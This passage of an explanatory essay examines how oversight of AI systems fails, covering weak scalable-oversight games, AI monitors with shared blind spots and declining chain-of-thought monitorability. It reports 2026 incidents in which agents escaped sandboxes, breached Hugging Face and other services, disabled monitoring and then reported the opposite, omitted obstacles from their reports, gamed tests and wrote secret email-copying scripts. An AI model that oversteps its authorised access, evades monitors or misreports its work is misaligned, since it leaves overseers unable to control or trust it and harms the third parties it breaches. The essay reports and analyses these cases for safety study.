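| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played company | 9.4% |

Debate had by far the highest success rate, but its 51.7 percent was barely better than the 50 percent a judge would get by tossing a coin. The success rates generally fell further as the gap grew.

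These figures already assume that the overseers use the best available number of steps. In nested oversight, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model and checks a stronger one still. Each step is easier than overseeing the strongest model directly, but every step has to succeed. If each of three steps succeeds 90 percent of the time, the whole chain succeeds only 73 percent of the time. In games that favoured the opponent, a single large step worked best.

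The researchers also considered what happens if people must repeat the process for each new generation of AI. If each generation carries a 10 percent risk of permanently losing control, the chance of still having control after seven generations is 0.9^7, or about 48 percent.

The trends within the games are more encouraging than the success rates. More capable models were better at judging debates, but no better at winning over the judge as debaters. The trend was less favourable in the game where the attacker writes code with hidden faults, because extra ability helped the attacker more than the overseer. Even there, more capable attackers were better only at producing faulty code that worked, not at deceiving the overseer.

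The games were much simpler than real work, and the hidden faults were often obvious to people. The researchers also told the models to act a part. The success rates at a 400-point gap are projections from lines that the researchers fitted to results between existing models. They are good evidence that oversight can become much weaker as the gap grows, but poor evidence of how often it would fail at a company.

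Companies may not be relying on these methods yet. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports progress in limited scenarios but no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production. It also reports no known research on how people could oversee very large volumes of AI output, such as the code and experiments from automated AI research.

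An optimist can reply that checking is often much easier than doing. For example, a computer can check a formal mathematical proof that no person could have found. Weak supervision can also work better than one might expect. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) describes research by Burns and colleagues in which strong models trained by weaker supervisors outperformed those supervisors on some but not all tasks.

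The first point is persuasive for work with a clear test of success, and companies could safely hand over much more of that work. It is less persuasive for open-ended research or business strategy, where Tomašev and colleagues expect checking to need expensive human labour. The second point shows that a model can outperform its supervisor, but the supervisor still can't tell which of the model's answers are wrong.

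A reviewer without the relevant expertise can miss an honest mistake, so checking results can fail even with a well-meaning system. The success rates in the four games, however, apply to an opponent that is trying to win. A system that flagged its own doubts would be easier to oversee.

### AI checking AI

When people can't keep up with the volume or difficulty of the work, the obvious response is to have AI systems check it. Anthropic already uses AI monitors to check the work of agents on its main internal research platform. AI monitors avoid the lapses that boredom causes in human reviewers, and a company can run several of them on the same work.

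Several monitors add a lot of protection only if they make different mistakes. Dung and Mai give an example with ten safeguards that each fail 10 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in 10 billion cases. If they always fail in the same cases, all ten fail together 10 percent of the time, which is no better than having one safeguard.

Monitors are more likely to share some of their blind spots than all of them, but even a partial overlap can let many more harmful actions through. Suppose a company has three monitors that each miss 10 percent of harmful actions. If their misses were independent, only one harmful action in 1,000 would get past all three. If half of each monitor's misses came from a blind spot that all three share, about one in 20 would get past, or 50 times as many. A fourth monitor with the same blind spot would hardly help.

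Dung and Mai's own analysis was theoretical and covered training methods and other ways of making AI safe, but not monitors. They tentatively concluded that many of these methods would fail under the same conditions. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) found that nine models used as monitors shared a blind spot. It showed no link to the models' capability and shrank greatly once the researchers told the models what to compare.

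Exame reports that AISI found a more worrying result in a security simulation. A newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reviewed records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. It missed 19 percent of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51 percent when it also saw GPT-6 Astra's full written reasoning. Convincing reasoning may have made the violations look acceptable, but OpenAI's documentation doesn't explain the result or give the number of records. AISI warned that models from the same family may have similar blind spots.

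Using monitors from different developers would probably reduce this risk, but developers may not want to share what their models write. OpenAI temporarily asked AISI to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models, and AISI said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. If a model writes that it is going to fake a result, a monitor can catch the plan before the model acts on it. In some experiments, monitors that read the chain of thought found problems that they missed when they saw only the actions, so the AISI result doesn't show that reading the chain of thought is useless.

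A chain of thought can leave out what influenced the answer. In April 2025, Anthropic gave two models hints about how to answer test questions. Exame reports that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 percent of the time. These figures may exaggerate the problem. In a later paper, Zaman and Srivastava showed that a hint can shape the written steps even if the model never mentions it. For some models, more than half of the explanations labeled unfaithful for omitting the hint counted as faithful by other measures.

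Researchers also measure whether a model can change its chain of thought on request, for instance by answering a genetics question without writing the word "chromosome". A low score is good, because a model that can't control its written reasoning can't easily use it to mislead a monitor. In March 2026, most models scored below 10 percent, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, and OpenAI considered this encouraging.

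Within six months, OpenAI's models became much more likely to follow instructions to change their reasoning. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* gives OpenAI's results on more than 13,000 tasks, for chains of thought of similar length. GPT-5.5 Thinking followed such instructions 1.7 percent of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1 percent, and GPT-6 Astra 60.9 percent.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it stated in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model had lower "monitorability" than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that its chain of thought contains less incriminating information about misbehaviour. Astra sometimes evaded monitoring in adversarial tests where OpenAI pushed it to do so. OpenAI stressed that its concern rested largely on these tests, but its system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, also reports lower monitorability in standard tests.

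OpenAI also found that Astra was better aligned than its predecessor. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. The lower count could well reflect a real improvement, but as with the blocked actions at Anthropic, it could also mean that the monitors miss more. The claim therefore needs support from checks that don't depend on the chain of thought.

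Some of the decline may come from design decisions. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra does part of its reasoning in a form other than natural language, although OpenAI researchers objected that the original report had caused undue alarm. The Russian business magazine Инк describes a later OpenAI study that also attributes the decline partly to training methods and the wish to save computing power. A smaller model that writes long chains of thought can sometimes match a larger one that writes short ones, and is easier to monitor, but it costs more to run. A company under competitive pressure might therefore give up some monitorability without intending to weaken its oversight.

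The same study found that models with more control over their reasoning weren't always better at getting past monitors. Developers can also monitor more than reasoning. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a system that looks for patterns in a model's internal activity, has other models review its reasoning and actions, and alerts people when something looks wrong. OpenAI tested the system by replaying records of an earlier incident in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The system raised the alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the break-in.

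A live incident in September is better evidence than that replay, because OpenAI already knew what had happened when it ran the replay. In September, a model in training reached the internet through a configuration error. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. This shows that layered monitoring can catch at least some real misbehaviour quickly, but not how much misbehaviour got past every layer.

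AI monitoring can fail even when no system is misaligned, because a monitor can miss a mistake if it shares blind spots with the system it checks. The decline in monitorability matters more if a system is misaligned, and most if it is scheming, because only a scheming system has a reason to keep its intentions out of what it writes.

### Measures that stand in for reality

Managers usually see sales figures, error rates, test results and progress reports rather than the work itself. These are useful as long as they accurately reflect the work, but an agent that does the work may also produce the reports and maintain the software behind them. People then learn about the agent's work only through the agent, like the shareholders and generals in Christiano's story.

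An agent can corrupt these records without any plan to deceive. The Replit coding agent's fabricated test results may be one example. Yan and colleagues describe another, from Anthropic's month-long trial of a model running a small shop. The model invented an interaction, made related false claims, and returned to normal after people corrected it. Nobody explained why the behavior started or stopped. A manager who read only the model's own account of the shop would have had trouble noticing the errors.

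Training can also teach a system to score well instead of doing good work. Researchers call this specification gaming, and *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models did it slightly more often when they reasoned for longer, although the size of the effect varied a lot between models. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a cybersecurity test that a configuration mistake had made impossible to solve. One model kept trying to cheat and even tried to get into AISI's testing systems from outside, which set off a security alert. AISI warns that its counts of cheating are lower bounds because its monitor may miss some cases.

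Sometimes agents alter the monitoring itself. The Geek's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI дважды отключили системы контроля в октябре*, a Russian summary of a Financial Times report, describes two incidents at OpenAI in October 2026. In each, an agent weakened a system meant to detect misbehaviour by AI agents, and in one the agent told staff the opposite of what it had done. OpenAI said both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards but interpreted standard coding instructions as permission to weaken them.

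That explanation suggests a misunderstanding more than a plot, although it doesn't account for the false report. At first, the difference hardly matters to anyone relying on the monitoring, because the alarm is off either way. It matters later, because an agent that made an honest mistake has no reason to resist when people restore the alarm.

The natural defence is to measure results in a way the agent can't affect. A shop can count its stock by hand, and a company can compare an agent's accounts with the bank's. Customers also complain when orders don't arrive, even if the delivery figures look fine. Most organisations today have many such outside sources, so they should usually find a large discrepancy fairly soon. Models may also be getting more honest. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8 was much less likely than any earlier model to fail to report flaws in code.

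These defences work best while AI systems do only part of the work. If the bank, the auditor and the customer all rely on similar agents, their records are no longer independent. Outside sources are also scarce for some of the most important work, such as testing the safety of new models.

### How the checks affect one another

All five checks can fail even if the AI system is aligned, and misalignment or scheming would make most of the failures harder to detect. When one check fails, people may rely more on another. If they get tired of approving actions, they may start judging only the results, and when the results become too difficult to judge, they may use AI monitors. Each change can be sensible, but together they can leave people depending on a few AI systems and figures that nobody checks independently.

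| Check | Warning signs | With a well-meaning system | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tests before release** | Models recognise tests more often, or small changes to a test change its results | Fails if the job differs from the test. Behaving well in tests to gain power requires scheming | Good evidence that models can recognise tests, mixed evidence on how much this changes their behaviour |
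| **Approving single actions** | People approve within seconds and almost never refuse, or switch approval off | Fails through volume and fatigue alone | Good experiments with older kinds of automation, little direct evidence on AI agents |
| **Judging results** | Reviewers accept work that they can't explain | Fails if the reviewer can't spot an honest mistake | Low estimated success rates in simple games, no documented use of scalable oversight in production |
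| **AI checking AI** | All the monitors come from one model family, or models put less of their reasoning in writing | Fails through shared blind spots. Deliberate concealment requires scheming | One striking simulation with no published sample size, a measured decline in monitorability, and some quick detection of a real incident |
| **Figures and reports** | An agent maintains the figures that people use to judge it, or its reports don't match outside records | Fails through false reports and misread instructions. Misalignment makes it worse | Several real incidents, but no reliable estimate of how common they are |

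## Does deploying in steps catch failures while they are still small?

Defenders of iterative deployment accept that every check on an AI system can miss something. They argue that developers don't have to foresee every failure if they give a new system limited work at first, watch it closely and can withdraw it when something goes wrong. A series of incidents in 2026 makes it possible to test this idea.

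### Why small steps could work

Even a good set of tests covers only the situations that somebody thought of. OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior," after a model designed to work alone for long periods had misbehaved inside the company. Earlier models had stopped when they ran into a restriction, but the new one often kept trying. OpenAI discovered this only by letting staff use the model.

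Starting small also makes failures less harmful. Suppose a fault causes an agent to delete the wrong files once in 1,000 tasks. If 50 employees each give the agent 20 tasks a day, they will see the fault about once a day and can restore the files from a backup. If a million customers used the agent at the same rate, it would delete the wrong files about 20,000 times on the first day.

OpenAI also argues that wide release makes society safer. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes an essay by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They wrote that if many people have access to AI, more of them can help society withstand and recover from the disruption it causes. They compared this to cars, which became safer through better roads, seat belts and traffic laws while people kept driving.

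### What has to go right

A small failure doesn't prevent a large one by itself. Suppose the shop whose agent issues refunds of up to $50 starts paying customers for things they never bought. The shop can safely raise the limit later only if five conditions hold:

1. Somebody sees the failure, perhaps by comparing refunds with orders.
2. It happens while the limit is still low, so the shop can afford the loss.
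3. The staff understand why the agent was fooled, and don't just ban the customers they caught.
4. The manager acts on it, even if this makes refunds slower.
5. The shop has time to try the repaired agent on small refunds before it raises the limit.

If any of these conditions fails, the shop may move on to $500 refunds with the fault still there. OpenAI acknowledges that failures its tests miss may have greater consequences as models take on longer and more complex tasks.

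### Failures that trial and error can miss

The best-known case against relying on this process is *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, by AI alignment researcher John Wentworth (2022). Wentworth agrees that trial and error works well in most fields, and thinks humanity will probably survive if it works for AI. He concludes that most of the danger lies in cases where it doesn't, and gives several examples of how it could fail.

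In one of Wentworth's examples, a software executive pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop their programs from reporting errors, so the dashboard improves but customers have as many problems as before. Wentworth thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly, has the same flaw because it fixes some problems and hides others. In one experiment, a simulated robot learned to hold its hand in front of a ball, which made it look to a human observer as if the robot had grasped the ball.

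Developers can reduce this risk by keeping some checks out of training, just as the executive could ask customers about errors instead of counting messages. But they also have to avoid training the model, even indirectly, to pass those checks.

In another of Wentworth's examples, the user doesn't know what to look for. He asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator for a garage. It works perfectly, and he publishes the plans without ever asking whether people could turn the generator into a bomb, which they easily can. Releasing the design in stages might have given an expert time to ask, but only if the early stages were private, because nobody can take back public plans.

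Asking an AI for warnings may not be enough. Wentworth imagines a medieval lord watching an enemy make gunpowder, which looks to him like a strange ritual. If one AI tells him that the powder will explode and another says that the ritual lets people see distant places, he doesn't know enough to judge between them. He could test a pinch of the powder, but Wentworth points out that he would then be mixing explosives in his own backyard, on instructions he doesn't understand from an AI he can't trust. A pinch is still much less dangerous than a barrel, so testing in small steps would help here. It would help less with a danger that appears only at full scale.

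His example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly but harmed people over decades of use. A laboratory test of the fuel would not have revealed that harm. This complicates OpenAI's comparison with cars. Crashes are visible immediately, so people could learn from them and add seat belts. Cars were also spreading lead during those decades, and people were much slower to deal with that.

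Wentworth puts the probability that trial and error will fail to align AGI close to 1. His examples don't justify that much confidence, because they show how trial and error can fail but not how often. One commenter objected that trial and error can work to different degrees, so better methods might turn a failure into a success. Wentworth replied that companies already fix the problems they can see, because customers complain and engineers file bug reports, so more work on such problems would rarely matter.

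### How many rounds?

Wentworth named a sudden jump in AI capabilities as one reason developers might have to succeed on the first try. In a comment on his post, the computer engineer Wei Dai replied that the real problem is irreversible catastrophe. Trial and error may eventually find a solution, but developers need one before they run out of tries. Wentworth agreed.

If each round has an independent chance p of solving the problem, the chance of solving it within N rounds is:

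P(solved in time) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose a company is a year away from a system whose failures nobody could reverse. The company needs four months to notice a failure, repair it and try again, and each round has a 50 percent chance of success. It has time for three rounds, so its chance of solving the problem in time is 87.5 percent. If it notices failures more slowly and each round takes six months, it has time for two rounds and its chance falls to 75 percent. If competition shortens the year to four months, the company has one round and a 50 percent chance. If nobody can see the problem, each round has no chance of success, so extra rounds don't help.

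Wei Dai added that the problem keeps changing as AI becomes more capable, so developers aren't making repeated attempts at the same problem. The formula may therefore be too optimistic.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute go further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers can practise as often as they like on AI systems too weak to overpower humanity, but will have only one try with the first system strong enough to do so, because if their methods fail on that system, nobody will be left to improve them.

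Practice on weaker systems could still help. Engineers can't repair most space probes after launch, but they can test the engines on the ground. Developers could also give a very capable system little power at first, so that a failure does limited damage. But this works only if they can keep the system within the limits they set, and in 2026 several systems got past such limits.

### OpenAI's long-running model

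OpenAI's limited internal use of a model for long tasks is the clearest success for iterative deployment. OpenAI told the model to post some results only on Slack, its internal messaging service. The model instead followed the task's general instructions and published the results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, after spending an hour finding a way around the restrictions meant to prevent this. In another case, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on.

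OpenAI's monitoring caught these failures, and the harm was small. However, the company could not reverse even a minor release of information. It quickly withdrew the GitHub post, but other people had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries in a public competition drew on the idea.

OpenAI paused the model and built new tests from the failures. It trained the model to remember instructions over long tasks, and added a monitor that checks whole sequences of actions and can pause the work. In replays of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access. By 20 July the model had been back in use for several weeks without seriously circumventing the safeguards.

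In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz praised the company for pausing but doubted that it had found the cause. He thinks iteration works if developers use it to find the underlying problem, but leaves them "sitting on a time bomb" if they keep patching symptoms. One failure that OpenAI called low-severity supports his doubts. The model issued a command to shut down every program it had permission to stop, which did nothing only because it timed out.

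### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI published its account of the long-running model on 20 July. On the same day, its investigators connected other OpenAI agents with an attack on Hugging Face, the company that hosts AI models. The agents had been taking a cybersecurity test in what was supposed to be a sealed environment. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they were looking for ways to pass the test. Its timeline shows how long the warning signs had been building up:

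| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a message for other agents, although OpenAI had not enabled communication between them |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees some of this activity, but the leaders who later handle the problem don't learn what it means |
| 4 July | The agents' activity causes an outage in a shared service |
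| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the service, and agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | An OpenAI security alert starts the investigation |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

The alert that led OpenAI to investigate came 68 days after the first message. California, which sued OpenAI in November, alleges that the company missed another warning. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026) reports the state's claim that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but that OpenAI thought the activity was part of the test and carried on. That would resemble the normalisation of deviance at NASA, where people came to see each new sign of danger as ordinary.

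Accounts differ on how OpenAI learned of the breach. OpenAI says its own security alert revealed it, but the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI claimed to have learned of it from Hugging Face. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack three days before OpenAI's alert.

The repair in early July shows why people need to understand a failure before they restart. OpenAI treated the outage as a security problem, removed exposed credentials, closed one known route and resumed testing. Rebuilding the service also happened to wipe the agents' messages. But OpenAI hadn't recognised that the agents were cooperating to get out, and by 8 July they were cooperating and getting out again.

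The harm was limited. The agents gained extensive access to Hugging Face's servers and took some private data and credentials. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that, according to Hugging Face, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently related to the tests. California says Hugging Face's security team spent two weeks repairing the damage. The agents also hacked four other services, which Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) doesn't name.

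Afterwards, OpenAI found that training had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating and that agents rarely gave up on impossible tasks. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI is now training models to stop safely when they can't complete a task.

OpenAI already had better safeguards but hadn't used them in these tests. It later found that the setup used for ChatGPT could make its models over 100 times less likely to attack computer infrastructure. OpenAI also monitored the reasoning of most internal coding agents but not of the models in this test, where monitoring would have raised an alarm before the break-in. This counts against Wentworth's claim that ordinary commercial pressure already provides nearly all the trial and error that would help. Customers had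 never used the model, so their complaints couldn't have exposed the problem, but researchers could have caught it with existing monitoring.

The breach also shows a gap in iterative deployment as companies usually describe it. A company may carefully choose which customers get a model at each stage while the model does its riskiest work earlier, during training and testing.

OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot", meaning a harmful failure short of catastrophe that shows a danger in time to act on it, but the term is accurate only if people do act.

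### Failures that took months to find

The breach led companies to search their records, and they found more incidents. By mid-October OpenAI had published details of 19. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that most had happened in May or June, months before OpenAI discovered or disclosed them. In one, on 26 June, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had given it. OpenAI found out in September.

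Also in June, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had initially refused it access. Its written reasoning contains several questions about whether this was ethical. Another AI system graded the work and marked some of the responses correct, the same mistake Wentworth's software executive made. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, argues that graders that overlook cheating reward it, which makes it more likely next time.

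Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a separate lawsuit against five AI companies, says that an agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database. The BBC reported the incident in September as an OpenAI agent infiltrating a government website.

Some incidents came to light only because outsiders found them. Researchers discovered about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI then admitted it had not disclosed the episode and promised rules for reporting such behaviour.

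Anthropic had this problem too. It first disclosed that its models had breached three organisations, then added a fourth incident. All four happened during cybersecurity tests that were connected to the internet by mistake. The Hindustan Times describes the damage. Claude Opus 4.7 reached a real business whose name resembled its fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package that real systems installed. An internal research model compromised unrelated accounts before stopping, and an early version of Opus 4.6 read a person's private information. The public probably didn't learn of that last incident for months, since Opus 4.6 came out in February and Anthropic made its disclosures between July and September.

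Anthropic stopped external cybersecurity tests and paused some riskier training for several weeks, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

Improved monitoring and a deliberate search uncovered many of these old incidents. But until a company finds a fault, it keeps deploying or testing systems that may have the same one. OpenAI's models failed in May and June in ways that could have helped it anticipate what happened in July, but it didn't know about most of those failures at the time.

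If California is right, the published list is also incomplete. The state says OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported only 27 incidents. As IBTimes UK points out, this doesn't mean there were 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson told NPR the lawsuit singles out one company for a challenge that every major laboratory has identified. That is a fair objection to blaming OpenAI alone, but it also suggests that the problem extends to other laboratories.

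### Two pauses

Acting on a warning can delay a company's training. In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its latest models intended for release had undergone a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer, while smaller runs and tests continued. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

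The second pause followed the escape of 20 September, when a configuration error let a model in training reach the internet. OpenAI's monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, a large improvement since July, but California alleges that the run continued for another two hours. In August OpenAI had said that for the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they couldn't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. If this alert was in that class and California is right, OpenAI broke its own rule within a month of announcing it.

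OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, so both pauses have ended. OpenAI says the second pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. California says it lasted five, apparently because it counts from OpenAI's announcement on 25 September.

OpenAI used the time to have teams of agents try to break out of its systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI repaired. It also blocked internet access during training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had also found new weaknesses in an earlier review. One of these weaknesses could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production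 safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified this.

In November OpenAI announced that outside researchers, including METR and Apollo Research, would get access to its internal systems. Инк reports that Apollo can examine only models and training periods that OpenAI has agreed to in advance, and that OpenAI can withhold material. Outsiders may still notice a failure that OpenAI's staff have come to treat as normal.

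### A shelved model and its successor

OpenAI stopped another problem before any customer was exposed to it. In late September it called off the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, as Hale (2026) reported in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Cancelling the release of a finished product is strong evidence that a company will act on a warning even when it costs money.

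Later events are less reassuring. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) about seven weeks later, on 17 November, and has since released GPT-6.2 Astra to paying customers. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's findings that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

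The similar scores could mean that the model is about as well aligned as its predecessor, but they are weaker evidence because this model recognises more tests. OpenAI is still investigating the omissions and has added instructions to its coding tool that reduce them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó dos modelos nuevos para ChatGPT* (2026). It therefore released the model before it fully understood the problem. That may be reasonable when the omission concerns a missing file in a small project, but leaving out an obstacle could matter much more if the same model reports on its own safety tests.

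### Scripts that never ran

On 18 November OpenAI disclosed an incident that is hard to explain. An internal model in training was writing a document about health and fitness priorities when the system condensed the record of the model's work to save space. *OpenAI-Agent baute Skripte für heimliche Mail-Blindkopie* (Schock, 2026) reports that the model then wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing emails to an unauthorised address, and called the recipient an "attacker" in its reasoning. It continued even after seeing its real task again. It never ran the scripts, no emails went out, and no customers were affected.

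OpenAI suspects that training models to resist prompt injection caused the behaviour. If it is right, a safety measure created a new fault, as a repair to ordinary software sometimes does. OpenAI found this failure early, while it was still small, as iterative deployment is meant to allow. But until it knows the cause, it can't be confident that a change to the training will remove the fault and not just this example of it.

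### Agents in customers' hands

Most of these failures happened inside AI companies, but released agents have had problems too. Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* describes a Reuters report on Muse, Meta's AI agent. One Meta employee realised that Muse had read private messages in the app Signal when it reminded the employee to answer one. Employees had written more than 24 internal posts about things Muse did without being asked. Meta called the Signal incidents isolated and blamed several others on hallucinations.

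Users also caught two of xAI's Grok Bot agents trying to get into apps on employees' accounts at a security company. The agents made 31 attempts in five days but got no data. One agent's owner had already told it four times not to act on its own.

Here, releasing agents did help people outside the developer respond. Signal blocked screenshots of its app, although its president said this was only a partial remedy. Altman and Pachocki hope for this kind of adaptation, but it leaves other organisations to protect themselves from agents they never chose to deploy.

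### How the cases compare

All these cases left time for another round, so the table covers only the other four conditions:

| Case | Did people see it? | Could they recover? | Did they understand it? | Did they act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Long-running model** | Yes, through monitoring | Yes, apart from the published idea | Partly | Yes |
| **Hugging Face breach** | Weeks after the first signs | Yes, after real harm | Largely, but only afterwards | Too little before the breach, much more afterwards |
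| **Anthropic's breaches** | Probably months late in one case | Mostly, but one model deleted records | At least the mistaken internet access | Yes |
| **OpenAI's June incidents** | Often months late | Apparently | Partly | Yes, once it found them |
| **September escape** | Within minutes | Yes | The configuration error, yes | Yes, but allegedly after two more hours |
| **GPT-6.1 Astra** | Yes, in internal tests | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
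| **Email scripts** | Yes | Yes, no harm done | No | Disclosed, with the cause still uncertain |
| **Consumer agents** | Yes, often through users | Apparently | Unclear | Partly |

We can only study failures that people survived, so any list of past cases, including this one, will contain only cases that left time for another round. We therefore can't infer from these cases whether people could recover from the first failure of a much more powerful system.

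The cases show companies learning. OpenAI took weeks to recognise what its agents were doing before the Hugging Face breach, but detected the September escape within minutes. The failures also did less damage over time. One led to a break-in at another company, a later one to a brief internet connection, and a third involved a model that never reached customers. Better monitoring and a greater willingness to stop probably helped, although luck may have played a part.

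There is less evidence that companies have fixed the underlying problem. The long-running model, the agents in July, GPT-6.1 Astra and the model that escaped in September all went beyond what people had authorised. The Hindustan Times reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, counted an average of 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, above the previous peak of 10.5 in March. The number of agents and the attention to their failures were probably rising too, so the increase doesn't show that each agent was failing more often. But it also doesn't suggest that companies were fixing the problem faster than the use of agents was growing.

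The speed of each round also matters. OpenAI's report and new safeguards came on 26 August, three and a half months after the agents' first unauthorised message on 12 May. If task horizons double about every three and a half months, as the latest reported figures suggest, a company's newest model may be able to handle tasks twice as long by the time the company has learned from one model's failure.

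## How could one failure become a catastrophe?

Most failures do limited damage, even on large tasks. The damage can be far greater if the system has privileged access, acts faster than people can respond, or runs as many copies that fail in the same way. It also grows if other systems depend on the one that fails or if nobody can undo what it did. Two software failures that didn't involve AI agents show how quickly this can happen.

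### Knight Capital

In 2012 Knight Capital handled about 10 percent of all trading in US-listed shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, described what went wrong at the firm in a 2013 order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's order router, the program that sent customers' orders to the exchanges, contained old code that the firm had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the part of the code that counted how many shares the router had already traded, and didn't retest the old code. In July 2012 it installed new code on the router's eight servers in stages. A technician missed one server, and installing in stages didn't help because nobody checked the work.

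On 1 August, seven servers worked properly, but on the eighth server customers' orders set off the old code. That code could no longer detect when an order had been filled, so it kept trading. According to the SEC (2013), the router sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill just 212. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost over $460 million.

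Knight had several chances to limit the loss. Its systems sent 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but staff didn't normally read such messages. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop the trading. When staff tried to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which set off the old code there too.

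The loss stopped growing when Knight's staff stopped the orders, and the fault was confined to one firm's router, which handled roughly 1 percent of US stock trading. Even so, the prices of 37 stocks moved by more than 10 percent while Knight's orders made up over half of the trading in them. The loss nearly bankrupted Knight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), and Knight later merged with another firm.

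The SEC also criticised Knight for reacting too narrowly to earlier incidents and not properly considering their root causes. In the pathway to AI catastrophe, organisations make the same mistake when they fix only the fault they can see.

### CrowdStrike

The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 hit many organisations at once, whereas Knight's fault was inside one firm. CrowdStrike released its faulty update relying on tests from March, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. The update was available for 78 minutes and crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports that these were under 1 percent of all Windows machines, but they included computers at hospitals and airlines.

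Withdrawing the update stopped the outage from spreading, but people still had to repair crashed computers by hand, as the Center for Internet Security's *Guidance for CrowdStrike Windows Outage* (2024) explains. Variety in operating systems also limited the damage, since computers running Linux or macOS didn't use the faulty file, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details on Today's Outage*. Ten days later, about 99 percent of the Windows computers running CrowdStrike's program were back online, according to the company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

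### What makes a failure grow

*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* splits the expected loss from an automated decision into three parts:

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm if there is a failure) × average severity of the harm

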